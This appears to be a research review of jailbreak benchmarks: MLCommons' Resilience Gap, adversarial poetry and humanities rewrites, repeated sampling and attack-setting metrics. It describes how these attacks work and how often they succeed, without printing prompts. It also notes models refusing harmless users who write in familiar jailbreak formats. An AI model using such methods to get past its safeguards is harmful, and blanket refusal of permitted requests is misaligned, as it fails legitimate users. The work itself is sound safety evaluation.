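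The type of attack mattered more than the hazard. Role-play and template attacks had a mean unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that put the request inside a wrapper or structured format had 32.8%, both more than 20 points above the overall baseline. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and two categories of small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only 1 to 4 points above the baseline. The benchmark's overall gap averages a few attacks that worked well with several that barely worked, whereas an attacker who knew which ones worked well would use only those.

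### What a negative gap could mean

A model unaffected by jailbreaks would respond to the underlying request as usual and have a gap of zero, so robustness to jailbreaks alone can't explain a negative gap. The jailbreak may make unsafe responses rarer, or it may make the judge report fewer of them. A small negative gap could also be due to chance, because each model's baseline comes from only 264 responses.

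Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say their results can't distinguish between them. One is real robustness. A model might treat a jailbreak as evidence that the user means harm, and so refuse a borderline request it would have answered without the jailbreak. This is sensible as long as the model still helps people whose requests are harmless.

Another possible explanation is that the model didn't understand the transformed prompt. If it can't decode an encoded request, it will give a confused or irrelevant reply, which counts as safe. Earlier research found that this protects models below a certain level of ability from encoding attacks, while more capable models can follow the instruction and become vulnerable. This explanation fits the low overall success of encoding attacks, but it fits the negative gaps less well because those occurred in three of the larger models,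 which should be better at decoding than the small ones.

Judging errors could also explain the negative gaps. If a response contains harmful content in encoded text or a story, the judge may miss it and count the response as safe. The judge can also inflate the baseline by flagging harmless responses to plain prompts. The judge in version 1.0 made many mistakes of both kinds, but MLCommons measured them on pooled responses, so its results don't show whether they were more common for the three models with negative gaps.

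Finally, the model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Training on known jailbreak formats could produce this behaviour. Such refusals probably explain why one role-play template in *JailbreakRadar* succeeded less often on Llama 3 than the plain questions did. They stop the attacks in the benchmark, but they may fail against a new format. They also block harmless users who write in a familiar one, such as a novelist setting up a role-play.

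Putting harmless requests through the same transformations would separate most of these explanations. The tester would take a harmless counterpart to each base prompt, check that the model answers it in plain form, and then apply the jailbreak. People would also need to label a sample of responses to both the plain and the jailbroken harmful prompts, without relying on the automated judge. The explanations predict different results:

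| Explanation | Harmless request with the jailbreak applied | Negative gap after human labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Real robustness | Model answers it correctly | Remains |
| Failure to understand | Model gives a confused or irrelevant reply | Remains |
| Refusal triggered by the look of a jailbreak | Model refuses it | Remains |
| Judge error | Model answers it correctly | Shrinks or disappears |

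The tester would have to do this separately for each category of attack, because the same model might refuse role-play immediately and fail to decode ciphers. Repeating the plain prompts several times would show whether chance could explain the gap.

Existing tests already include harmless requests, which can reveal whether a model refuses too much in general. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar but unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones about the same type of harm. However, a test can detect refusals caused by a jailbreak's format only if its harmless requests use that format too.

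Maple and colleagues say they may test the two refusal triggers separately in future work. They also expect the better judge and larger set of human labels planned for version 1.1 to help explain the negative gaps. For now, it's reasonable to conclude that these eleven attacks did not make Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.6 measurably less safe on average. It's unknown whether the models would resist other attacks or still help legitimate users who write in the same formats.

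### Why the smaller gap is not evidence of progress

The gap between plain and jailbroken results was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 a year later. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this drop as direct evidence that models became safer, because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. Pairing makes the plain and jailbroken results comparable only within a single version.

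The choice of models alone could account for much of the fall. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had a mean gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the average in version 0.5. The overall figure is low because the other five models were large and had a mean gap near zero. MLCommons had aimed for five models of each size, which would have given an overall gap of about 10 points with the same averages. The 39 models in version 0.5 are anonymous, so outsiders can't work out what that version's gap would have been with the newer mix of sizes.

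The prompts also changed. Version 0.5 used 1,200 prompts without the screening described above, and its baseline unsafe rate was 20.1%, compared with 11.1% in version 1.0. For violent crimes, the baseline fell from about 25% to under 2%. A lower baseline can shrink the gap in percentage points even if the jailbreaks work just as well in relative terms. The jailbreaks roughly doubled the unsafe rate in version 0.5, but doubling the baseline in version 1.0 would have produced a gap of only about 11 points.

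The table of hazards also suggests that more has changed than the models' general robustness. Hate had the largest gap in version 0.5 and one of the smallest in version 1.0. If models had simply become better at resisting jailbreaks, the gaps would probably have shrunk more evenly, though uneven safety training could also produce this pattern. The removal of specialised advice can't explain the overall change, because its gap in version 0.5 was close to the average.

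Models may still have improved, and better safety training may partly explain the near-zero gaps of the large models. Testing this would require running the same prompts, attacks and judge on older and newer models from the same developers. Rerunning some of the 39 original models on version 1.0 would show how much of the fall came from the change of test.

### Keeping the attacks secret

MLCommons doesn't disclose the attacks it used, the transformed prompts, the code or the models that make up its judge. Maple and colleagues give two main reasons. The material could help real attackers, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch once people have downloaded them. Developers could also train their models on it. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

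The base prompts are only partly secret at present. MLCommons chose them from a public list of 12,000, but developers don't know which 264 it chose. Future versions will draw on AILuminate's private prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AILuminate also has reserve sets of prompts, so its operators can replace those in use.

But outsiders can't check whether MLCommons implemented the attacks properly. This matters because Maple and colleagues sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that don't transfer well from one model to another. These explanations are all plausible, but a mistake in the code would also make an attack look weak.

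Chao and colleagues took the opposite approach with JailbreakBench and published their successful prompts. When methods are published, other researchers can check many results. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used a team of AI agents to turn papers on 30 attacks into working code. The success rates they measured were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so it is weaker evidence that any particular attack was reproduced accurately. Anyone who doubts one of the results can look up the original paper and try to reproduce the attack again.

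MLCommons' compromise is to keep complete records and show them to authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attack code. That is better than no review, but weaker than having an unconnected team repeat the test.

MLCommons could also publish some results without revealing any prompts. Each model's score by category of attack would be the most useful for understanding the negative gaps. For instance, if Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses only under encoding attacks, misunderstanding or judge error would be a more likely explanation. Maple and colleagues are withholding these scores mainly because they can't yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. They plan to publish the scores once they can, although for indiscriminate weapons they expect to keep reporting only results pooled across models.

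Benchmark prompts are harder to keep secret from the developers of closed models, who normally run the model and can see every prompt. MINT Research describes a collaboration with Google DeepMind that hid the evaluator's prompts from Google. The partners published the method but no score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model they used. If the method works at scale, MLCommons could test closed models without giving their developers a copy of the benchmark.

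## How standard transformations compare with stronger ones

MLCommons builds its benchmark from widely known jailbreaks. A model might do well on it because it resists jailbreaks in general, or only because its developers trained it against these particular jailbreaks. One way to find out which is to rewrite the same base prompts in a less familiar way and see whether the model gives more unsafe responses.

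In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite 1,200 MLCommons prompts as poems. They sent each prompt and its poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the leading models when the paper came out in November 2025. The unsafe-response rate rose from 8.08% on the plain prompts to 43.07% on the poems, an increase of 34.99 percentage points.

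For comparison, the paper cites version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, in which the reference transformations raised the unsafe rate from 20.11% to 39.93%, or by 19.82 percentage points. The paper draws inconsistent conclusions from this comparison. In one passage, the increase from poetry is "of similar magnitude" to the MLCommons increase, but in the next section it is "significantly larger". The second passage also gives the reference rates as roughly 10% and 20%, although the paper's table has 20.11% and 39.93%. This error leaves the ratio at about 2 but halves the increase in percentage points.

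### Why the choice of scale matters

The last three rows of this table don't appear in the paper. They follow from the rates it reports.

| Measure | Poetry | MLCommons v0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, plain prompts | 8.08% | 20.11% |
| Unsafe, transformed prompts | 43.07% | 39.93% |
| Increase in percentage points | 34.99 | 19.82 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Net share of safe responses lost | 38% | 25% |

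Poetry has the larger effect on every measure, but how much larger depends on the measure. Its increase in percentage points is about 1.8 times the MLCommons increase, its ratio is 2.7 times as large, and its odds ratio is 3.3 times as large.

The unsafe rate rises 15.17 points more in the poetry study than in the MLCommons study. The poetry study's lower baseline accounts for 12.03 of those points, and the unsafe rates on the transformed prompts differ by only about 3 points. Whether poetry is much stronger therefore depends mainly on why plain prompts drew so many fewer unsafe responses in the poetry study.

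For sexual content, which attack appears stronger depends on whether we compare the increases in the unsafe rate or the rates under attack. MLCommons' transformations raised the unsafe rate from 40.72% to 47.13%, and poetry raised it from 11.90% to 36.54%. Poetry caused the larger increase (24.64 points against 6.41), but the unsafe rate under attack was higher with MLCommons' transformations. The same is true of child sexual exploitation and of suicide and self-harm.

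A judge's mistakes also affect the scales differently. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 13% of the safe ones. True unsafe rates of 8% and 43% would then appear as about 20% and 50%, and the ratio would fall from 5.4 to 2.5. The share of safe responses lost would stay at 38%, because the judge mislabels the same fraction of safe responses in both conditions. If the judge instead missed a fixed share of unsafe responses and never flagged a safe one, the ratio would stay the same and the difference in points would shrink. No single scale is protected against both kinds of error, so it is hard to fix a comparison between studies with different judges by changing the scale.

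### Different models and different judges

Bisconti and colleagues treat the two studies as using the same base prompts. If so, the 12-point difference between the baselines must come mostly from the models and the judging. MLCommons tested 39 anonymous open-weight models and used one model as the judge. Bisconti and colleagues tested both open and closed models and took a majority vote among three judges.

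They suggest that their baseline is lower because their judges were slower to call a response unsafe. A safer group of models would also lower the baseline, but the closed models don't seem to be the main reason. The study's 12 open-weight models average 9.6% on the plain prompts, which is still less than half of MLCommons' baseline, and 54.1% on the poems. Their increase of 44.5 points is larger than the overall one, so limiting the comparison to open models makes poetry look stronger. But the 39 models in the MLCommons study may have been older or less carefully trained, and nobody outside MLCommons can check this.

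In the poetry study, all three judges (GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) were also among the 25 targets, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the poems as well. Maple and colleagues prohibit this kind of overlap in the MLCommons benchmark, though they once broke that rule by accident. The overlap had no obvious effect on the poetry results, since the three judges' own increases were 8.12, 54.28 and 33.75 points, but a smaller bias would be hard to detect without other judges for comparison.

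Another problem is that the MLCommons figure averages attacks that Goel and colleagues found to be very uneven in strength, while the poetry figure describes a single attack. Poetry could be stronger than the average attack in such a set and still be weaker than the best ones. In version 1.0, the strongest category (role-play and templates) had an unsafe rate about 25 points above the overall baseline. That is closer to poetry's 35 points than the benchmark's overall gap of 7.57 points is, although the models, prompts and judges were again different.

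### The spread across models

The average increase was 35 points, but only three of the 25 models had an increase of between 30 and 40 points. Ten rose by more than 50 points, and seven rose by less than 10 or fell. The table shows six of the models, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, poems (%) | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 8.81 | 76.71 | 67.90 | 8.7 |
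| Magistral Medium | 22.92 | 77.19 | 54.27 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.93 | 55.44 | 52.51 | 18.9 |
| Grok 4 | 16.04 | 34.40 | 18.35 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 8.94 | 8.12 | 10.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 | −1.68 | 0.3 |

DeepSeek Chat V3.1 had the largest increase in percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the only decrease. The paper's abstract says that poetry produced success rates "up to 18 times higher" than prose, which matches the ratio for Qwen3-Max. That ratio is high mainly because the model's baseline was only 2.93%. Magistral Medium had a slightly larger increase in points but a ratio of only 3.4. GPT-OSS 120B has a higher ratio than DeepSeek Chat V3.1, even though its increase in points was about an eighth as large. The introduction instead says "up to three times", a figure that most of the models exceeded.

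The average increase also varied by company, from 3.12 points for Anthropic's models to 6.95 for OpenAI's and 62.15 for DeepSeek's. A researcher who tested only Anthropic's models would have concluded that poetry was a weak attack. In the GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted poetry better than the larger ones, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that less capable models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. But GPT-OSS 20B had a larger increase than GPT-OSS 120B, so this explanation doesn't hold for every family.

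### How much of the effect comes from verse

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that a change of style alone is enough to get past a model's safety training. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, give some reasons for caution in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*. They tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on the MLCommons prompts and probably the same set of DeepSeek-R1 poems. The unsafe rate rose from 10.44% on the prompts to 46.92% on the poems. People checked the automated judges' labels, so judge error is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

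However, the paper also prints the instructions given to DeepSeek-R1, which included more than writing in verse. Some of the other instructions could have made an unsafe answer more likely even in prose. If the earlier study used the same instructions, its 35-point increase measures the effect of the whole rewriting procedure, not just poetic form.

Sorokoletova and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of individual poetic features by adding or removing them in 30 pairs of prompts. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe responses into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe responses. They attribute those seven changes to the different words the rhymes required, not to the rhyme itself. They conclude that no single poetic feature explains the effect, which seems to come from several changes in style and wording together.

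The increase is still just as important for safety, since an attacker can use the whole procedure. But calling the comparison "poetry against standard jailbreaks" can mislead. A fairer description is that one automated rewriting method, which included verse, did better on the models it was tested on than a mixed set of known attacks did on other models.

### The 62% figure

Before the large experiment, Bisconti and colleagues tested 20 hand-written poems on the same 25 models. Of the 500 responses, 310 (62%) were unsafe. This is one of the paper's headline results, and the abstract says it substantially exceeds "non-poetic baselines".

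The paper doesn't report a baseline for these 20 requests. One table gives results for each model and another for each poem, but neither includes results for the same requests in prose. The researchers say they test their hypotheses with matched pairs of prose and poetry, but they report results only for the pairs from the MLCommons prompts. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) repeats the 62% and assumes a baseline, saying that the models "readily refused" the same requests in prose.

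The 8.08% baseline can't replace the missing baseline for the hand-written poems, because it was measured on different prompts. The MLCommons prompts are spread evenly over 12 hazards, including defamation and intellectual property, while the hand-written poems concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Models may discuss these subjects more or less often when asked in plain prose, so the increase due to the poems could be large or small.

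The closest thing to a matched baseline comes from the later study, in which Sorokoletova and colleagues paired 20 poems with 20 prose prompts in the same four areas. They don't say whether the poems were the original 20. They labelled Qwen3-14B's responses by hand and found 7 unsafe responses to the poems and 6 to the prose. A difference of one response on one fairly small model can't show that the poems had no effect. But the model responded unsafely to 30% of the prose prompts, so we can't assume that models refuse such requests in plain form.

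It's also unclear how Bisconti and colleagues chose the poems. A table caption calls them the "Top 20", which may mean they picked the most successful ones from a longer list. If so, the 62% overstates how well a typical hand-written poem would work. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that used 40 prompts based on stories, explicitly reports success rates by company and by model size for its ten best-performing prompts. Those rates show what the best prompts could do, but they don't estimate the method's average effect.

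### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

In April 2026, members of the same group published a larger test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite MLCommons prompts with five methods, each of which presents the harmful request as a literary or scholarly exercise. Poetry is not one of the five. They tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

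The models gave unsafe responses to 3.84% of the original prompts. Under the five methods, the rate ranged from 36.8% to 65.0%, so even the weakest method added 33 percentage points. The overall rate under these methods is 55.75% in one part of the paper and 55.14% in another. The first figure is 51.9 points higher than the rate for the original prompts and 14.5 times as large, with an odds ratio of about 32.

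Galisai and colleagues tested all five methods on the same group of models with the same judges, so the differences between the methods are easier to interpret than the difference from MLCommons' results. The strongest method's success rate was about 28 percentage points higher than the weakest's. A benchmark that included only one of these methods could therefore make models look much more or much less resistant to this kind of rewriting, depending on which method it used.

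Five models appear under the same name in both this study and the poetry one:

| Model | Unsafe, poems (%) | Unsafe, humanities rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.94 | 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 23.26 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.44 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.61 | 61.5 |

All five models did worse on the humanities rewrites, and those that had resisted poetry best worsened the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe responses to poems than to plain prompts, but about a quarter of its responses to the humanities rewrites were unsafe. The rate for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 was lower, at 15.6%, so Haiku's low rate on poetry is not evidence that smaller models are safer in general.

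The contrast is even sharper for two models from version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. GPT-OSS 120B had a Resilience Gap of only 3.3 points but an unsafe rate of 55.6% in the humanities benchmark. Gemma 4 31B had a negative gap but an unsafe rate of 68.4% in the humanities benchmark. This is probably the best available evidence that a model with a small gap under reference transformations can still have a serious weakness.

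Part of the contrast may come from the judging. Galisai and colleagues told their three judges to mark a response unsafe whenever they were uncertain. This rule could raise the rate for the rewritten prompts much more than the 3.84% baseline, because a long analysis of an invented text is more often ambiguous than a plain refusal. The judges were again among the models tested, and one of them had written the prompts.

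The five methods change the style of each request and also put it into a template that gives the model an analytical task. This makes them partly similar to the role-play and wrapper attacks that did best in the MLCommons benchmark. They may succeed because the style is unfamiliar, because the task distracts the model from the harm, or both. Since MLCommons hasn't published scores by model and attack category, outsiders can't check whether GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B were already vulnerable to its strongest attacks.

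Judging and averaging could explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a jump from a negative gap to 68.4%. More likely, these models recognise many of the reference attacks and handle unfamiliar ones much worse. The newest models in the humanities benchmark date from early 2026, so its rates may not hold for models released since.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

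The tests of the reference attacks, the poems and the humanities rewrites are all limited because researchers prepared each prompt in advance and sent it only once. A real attacker could read a refusal, change the prompt and try again, or switch to another method.

An attacker who can use any prompt in a fixed set and also invent new ones will succeed at least as often as the set does on the same requests and system. If the judge is accurate, the fixed set's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve. The same is true of the stronger transformations. The best of the five humanities methods succeeded 65.0% of the time. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, as Goel and colleagues point out, someone who tried all five on each request would succeed at least that often.

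The true risk can be much higher than the lower bound. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a report on 15 models by a company that sells AI security products, argues that HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate understate the risk from repeated attempts because they test only single exchanges.

An alternative is to let skilled testers adapt their attacks and to measure how much effort they need. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, under identical conditions. Such tests are closer to real attacks, but their results depend on the testers' skill and are harder for others to repeat. A fixed set of transformations is still useful for tracking changes in a model, but attackers may succeed more often than its results suggest.

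### A test that would settle the comparison

To find out whether poetry or any other new transformation is stronger than the reference attacks, a researcher would have to test them in the same experiment. Every target would receive the same base prompts in their plain version, in each reference transformation and in the new one. The generation settings, the number of attempts and the amount of tuning beforehand would also be the same throughout. The researcher would need one rule for failed rewrites too, because Bisconti and colleagues discarded them while Maple and colleagues replaced them.

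The same judge, which would not be one of the targets, would label all the responses without being told which transformation produced them. People would check a sample from each condition. To learn whether verse itself matters, the researcher could add a prose version written under the same instructions except for the request for verse.

Sharing the plain prompts would also remove most of the difficulty with scales. If $b$ is the baseline rate for a target, $a_{\text{new}}$ its unsafe rate under the new transformation and $a_{\text{ref}}$ its rate under a reference one, the difference between the two increases is

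$$(a_{\text{new}} - b) - (a_{\text{ref}} - b) = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{ref}}$$

The baseline cancels out when the two transformations are compared. The ratio and the odds ratio would also rank them in the same order because, for a fixed baseline, both rise with the unsafe rate under attack. The researcher should report each reference attack separately so that readers can compare the new transformation with the strongest attack as well as with the average.

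MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, so only its staff or an authorised researcher could run this test with the reference set. Anyone else could run it with published attacks, such as those in HarmBench.

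## Experiments on the number of attempts and the attack's settings

The ASR depends on how many times the attacker sends a request and with what settings, as well as on how the request is transformed. Several teams have measured the effects of attempts and settings by changing the procedure while keeping the harmful requests the same.

### Asking the plain question again

The simplest of these experiments uses no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar*, in their original wording, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They collected 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 2.0 and counted the question as a success if any response passed the judge. The ASR was 83%. In the original study, the plain questions had an ASR of 31% with one response each, while the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. Most of the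 other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

Repetition alone therefore seems to have done nearly as well as the best jailbreak, but the two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses, but they may not have. Their judge was a small classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained for Generation Exploitation, and it sometimes counted responses containing no words as successes. Text generated at a temperature of 2.0 is often incoherent, and with 50 responses per question, a single such error is enough to count the attack on that question as successful.

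*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a later experiment in which 50 AdvBench requests were sent to the same model 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. None of the requests had succeeded with a single response. After 100 responses, the ASR was 80% using the classifier from Huang and colleagues, but 50% using a Qwen3 model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria. An informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%.

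Even 50% is more than the 30% that the best of the paper's eight jailbreaks scored on Llama 2 with the Qwen3 judge. The comparison is unfair because the jailbreaks had between 1 and 25 responses per request and the plain requests had 100. But it shows how a jailbreak could get a high best-of-K score even if its transformation added nothing.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models somewhat newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. It used 313 plain requests from StrongREJECT and sampled 10,000 responses to each at a temperature of 1.0. The table compares the results with a single response at temperature zero.

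| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, 1 response | At least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, even a very accurate judge can inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would report harmful answers to about 63% of requests from a model that always refused. The judge did better than that on at least one model, Olmo 3, where it reported harmful answers to 17.9% of requests. Even if all of these were evenly spread errors, it would have wrongly flagged only about one refusal in 50,000. It may have made more errors on the other models, so the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is less certain than the general finding that repetition uncovers many more failures.

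The increase varies greatly between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B both looked very safe with one response, but after 10,000 responses Llama had answered about four times as many requests as Olmo. None of these papers resampled plain harmful requests on a leading closed model, so the size of the effect on such models is unknown.

### Why the average can stay flat while best-of-K rises

Huang and colleagues concluded that some generation settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original 100 requests and 49 settings, but took 49 responses under each setting. They could then calculate each setting's average success rate for a single response and its best-of-49 rate.

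On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the one-response rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random, because randomness spread the successes across more requests. At low temperature, a request tended to succeed nearly every time or never. At higher temperatures, many requests that had usually succeeded did so less often, and many that had never succeeded occasionally did.

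An invented example with 100 requests shows why this matters:

| Setting | Chance of success per response | One-response ASR | Best-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low randomness | 100% for 20 requests, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| High randomness | 80% for 20 requests, 5% for 80 | 20% | 94% |

For the 20 easy requests, a drop in the success rate per response from 100% to 80% makes practically no difference to the attacker, because at least one of 49 responses is still almost certain to succeed. For the other 80, a rise from 0% to 5% gives about a 92% chance of at least one success. The average success rate per response therefore stays the same, while the best-of-K score rises.

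The 7B model's one-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so some of the 83% in the resampling experiment probably comes from a higher chance of success per response and not just from the extra tries.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern on newer models. The study tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each request got 20 responses, from five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Yet the average rate of full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1.0,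 where it was 3.0%. Larsen warns that this low rate may reflect less coherent text rather than more caution.

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help, and some came from the judge's inconsistency. The changes also depended heavily on the topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label for 89% of the copyright requests, which were therefore classed as unstable, while none of the self-harm requests were. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore show a larger effect from repetition than one whose requests the model either always or never answers.

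### How a change of budget reverses a ranking

The number of tries can also determine which of two jailbreaks appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares two jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B, using 50 AdvBench requests and the Qwen3 judge. One places the request in a fictional scenario, and the other has the model rephrase the request over several rounds. In the main test, the fictional-scenario attack got one response per request and scored 32%. The rephrasing attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, or up to 25 responses per request, and scored 64%.

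The researchers then allowed both attacks up to five responses. The fictional attack rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack fell to 16%, so rephrasing went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

The fictional attack's 34-point gain is fairly easy to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If all 50 requests had the same 32% chance of success, five tries would raise the ASR to about 85%. If each request always succeeded or always failed, the ASR would stay at 32%. The measured 66% lies between these limits.

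The rephrasing attack's loss of 48 points has at least two possible causes that the experiment can't separate, because cutting five searches to one reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points. Each revision builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may never recover. Five searches of one round each would use five responses, the same as the single long search, so comparing these versions would show how much the starting points matter. Even then, the two attacks would not use the same amount of compute, since rephrasing needs extra calls to the model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. The researchers ran each version only once and don't claim that another run would give the same difference.

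Feng and colleagues ran each attack up to 1,000 times without changing its structure and tracked its success rate. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the attack based on small random changes had overtaken the one that appends machine-generated text by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, their success rates were 92.6% and 75.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the appended-text attack was slightly ahead after 1,000 tries, at 100% against 97.6%, so neither attack was better on both models even with that many tries.

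The experiment also doesn't show how much the random changes contributed. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks but didn't test repeating the plain request 1,000 times, which could have had a considerable success rate by itself.

Rankings of models can reverse in the same way. In the test by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 responses per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen. A company choosing the safer of the two would need to know roughly how many times users could repeat a request.

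### Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage

Most jailbreaks have settings of their own, such as the number of rounds or the template for the prompt, and papers often report only the combination that worked best. In their May 2026 paper on this practice, Maple and colleagues propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the relative gap between the best setting and the average setting:

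$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{mean}}}{A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the highest ASR among the settings tested and $A_{\text{mean}}$ is their average. A VSM of zero means that all the settings worked equally well, while a value close to 1 means that the best one was far from typical. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of base prompts that succeeded under at least one setting:

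$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{n}$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of prompts that succeeded under setting $v$ and $n$ is the number of prompts.

One of their examples is PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly revises the request based on the target's replies. They tested it on Mistral 7B with 100 HarmBench prompts, using three templates and one, two or three rounds of revision, for nine settings in total. The best setting had an ASR of 69% and the average was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. At least one setting succeeded on 88 of the 100 prompts, 19 more than the best setting alone.

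The nine settings behind the VSM of 0.425 differ in both the template and the number of rounds, which is another form of budget. The VSM alone therefore doesn't show how much the choice of template matters. The next table separates the two. The VSM and the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Rounds | Best template | Mean of the three | VSM | Measured union | Union if successes were independent |
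|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% | 0.17 | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 47% | 40% | 0.15 | 75% | 79% |
| 3 | 69% | 59% | 0.14 | 88% | 93% |

Fixing the number of rounds lowers the VSM from 0.425 to between 0.14 and 0.17, so most of the original value comes from including runs in which the attacker had fewer chances.

VSM also depends on which settings the researchers include. If they added nine settings that never worked, the average for PAIR would halve and the VSM would rise to about 0.71, although the attack would be no weaker or harder to use. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which settings they tested. Without that list, readers can't compare one VSM with another.

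Union Coverage has a different weakness. It counts a prompt as a success if any of several runs succeeded, so it is a best-of-K score and can only rise as researchers add settings. With three rounds, the union of the three templates is based on up to nine responses per prompt, compared with three for the best template.

Maple and colleagues attribute the extra coverage to complementary templates, which succeed on different prompts. This idea can be tested against the last column of the table, which shows what the union would be if each template's successes fell on the prompts at random, independently of the others. Templates that specialised in different prompts would produce a larger union than this. The measured unions are slightly smaller, as expected if chance played the same part in each template's success and the same prompts tended to be easy for all of them.

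The proper control is to run the best template three times and calculate the share of prompts on which at least one run succeeds. If every prompt had the same 69% chance of success on each run, that share would be 97%. If the outcome for a given prompt never varied, it would stay at 69%. The reported 88% lies between these figures, so the benefit of using different templates could be large or zero.

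Union Coverage is still useful to a defender who wants to know how many prompts a model would fail on if an attacker tried everything, but it doesn't show that variety, rather than repetition, caused the failures.

### An encoding attack that worked best without encoding

The paper's other example is the attack that hides requests in a made-up code, which it first teaches to the model through examples. One setting controls how many of the 26 letters stay the same, and the researchers tried six values from 0 to 26. On Mistral 7B, the attack had a best ASR of 81% and an average of 16%.

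The value of 26 produced the highest ASR on all three models tested. By the paper's definition, this means the code left every letter unchanged, so the model received the request in ordinary English, along with some examples. The rest of the data also fits this definition. When the code changed every letter, the ASR was zero under every setting for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B, which would probably struggle to read such a code because they are small.

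| Model | Mean ASR, no letters changed (6 settings) | Mean ASR, some letters changed (30 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.5% | 0.6% |
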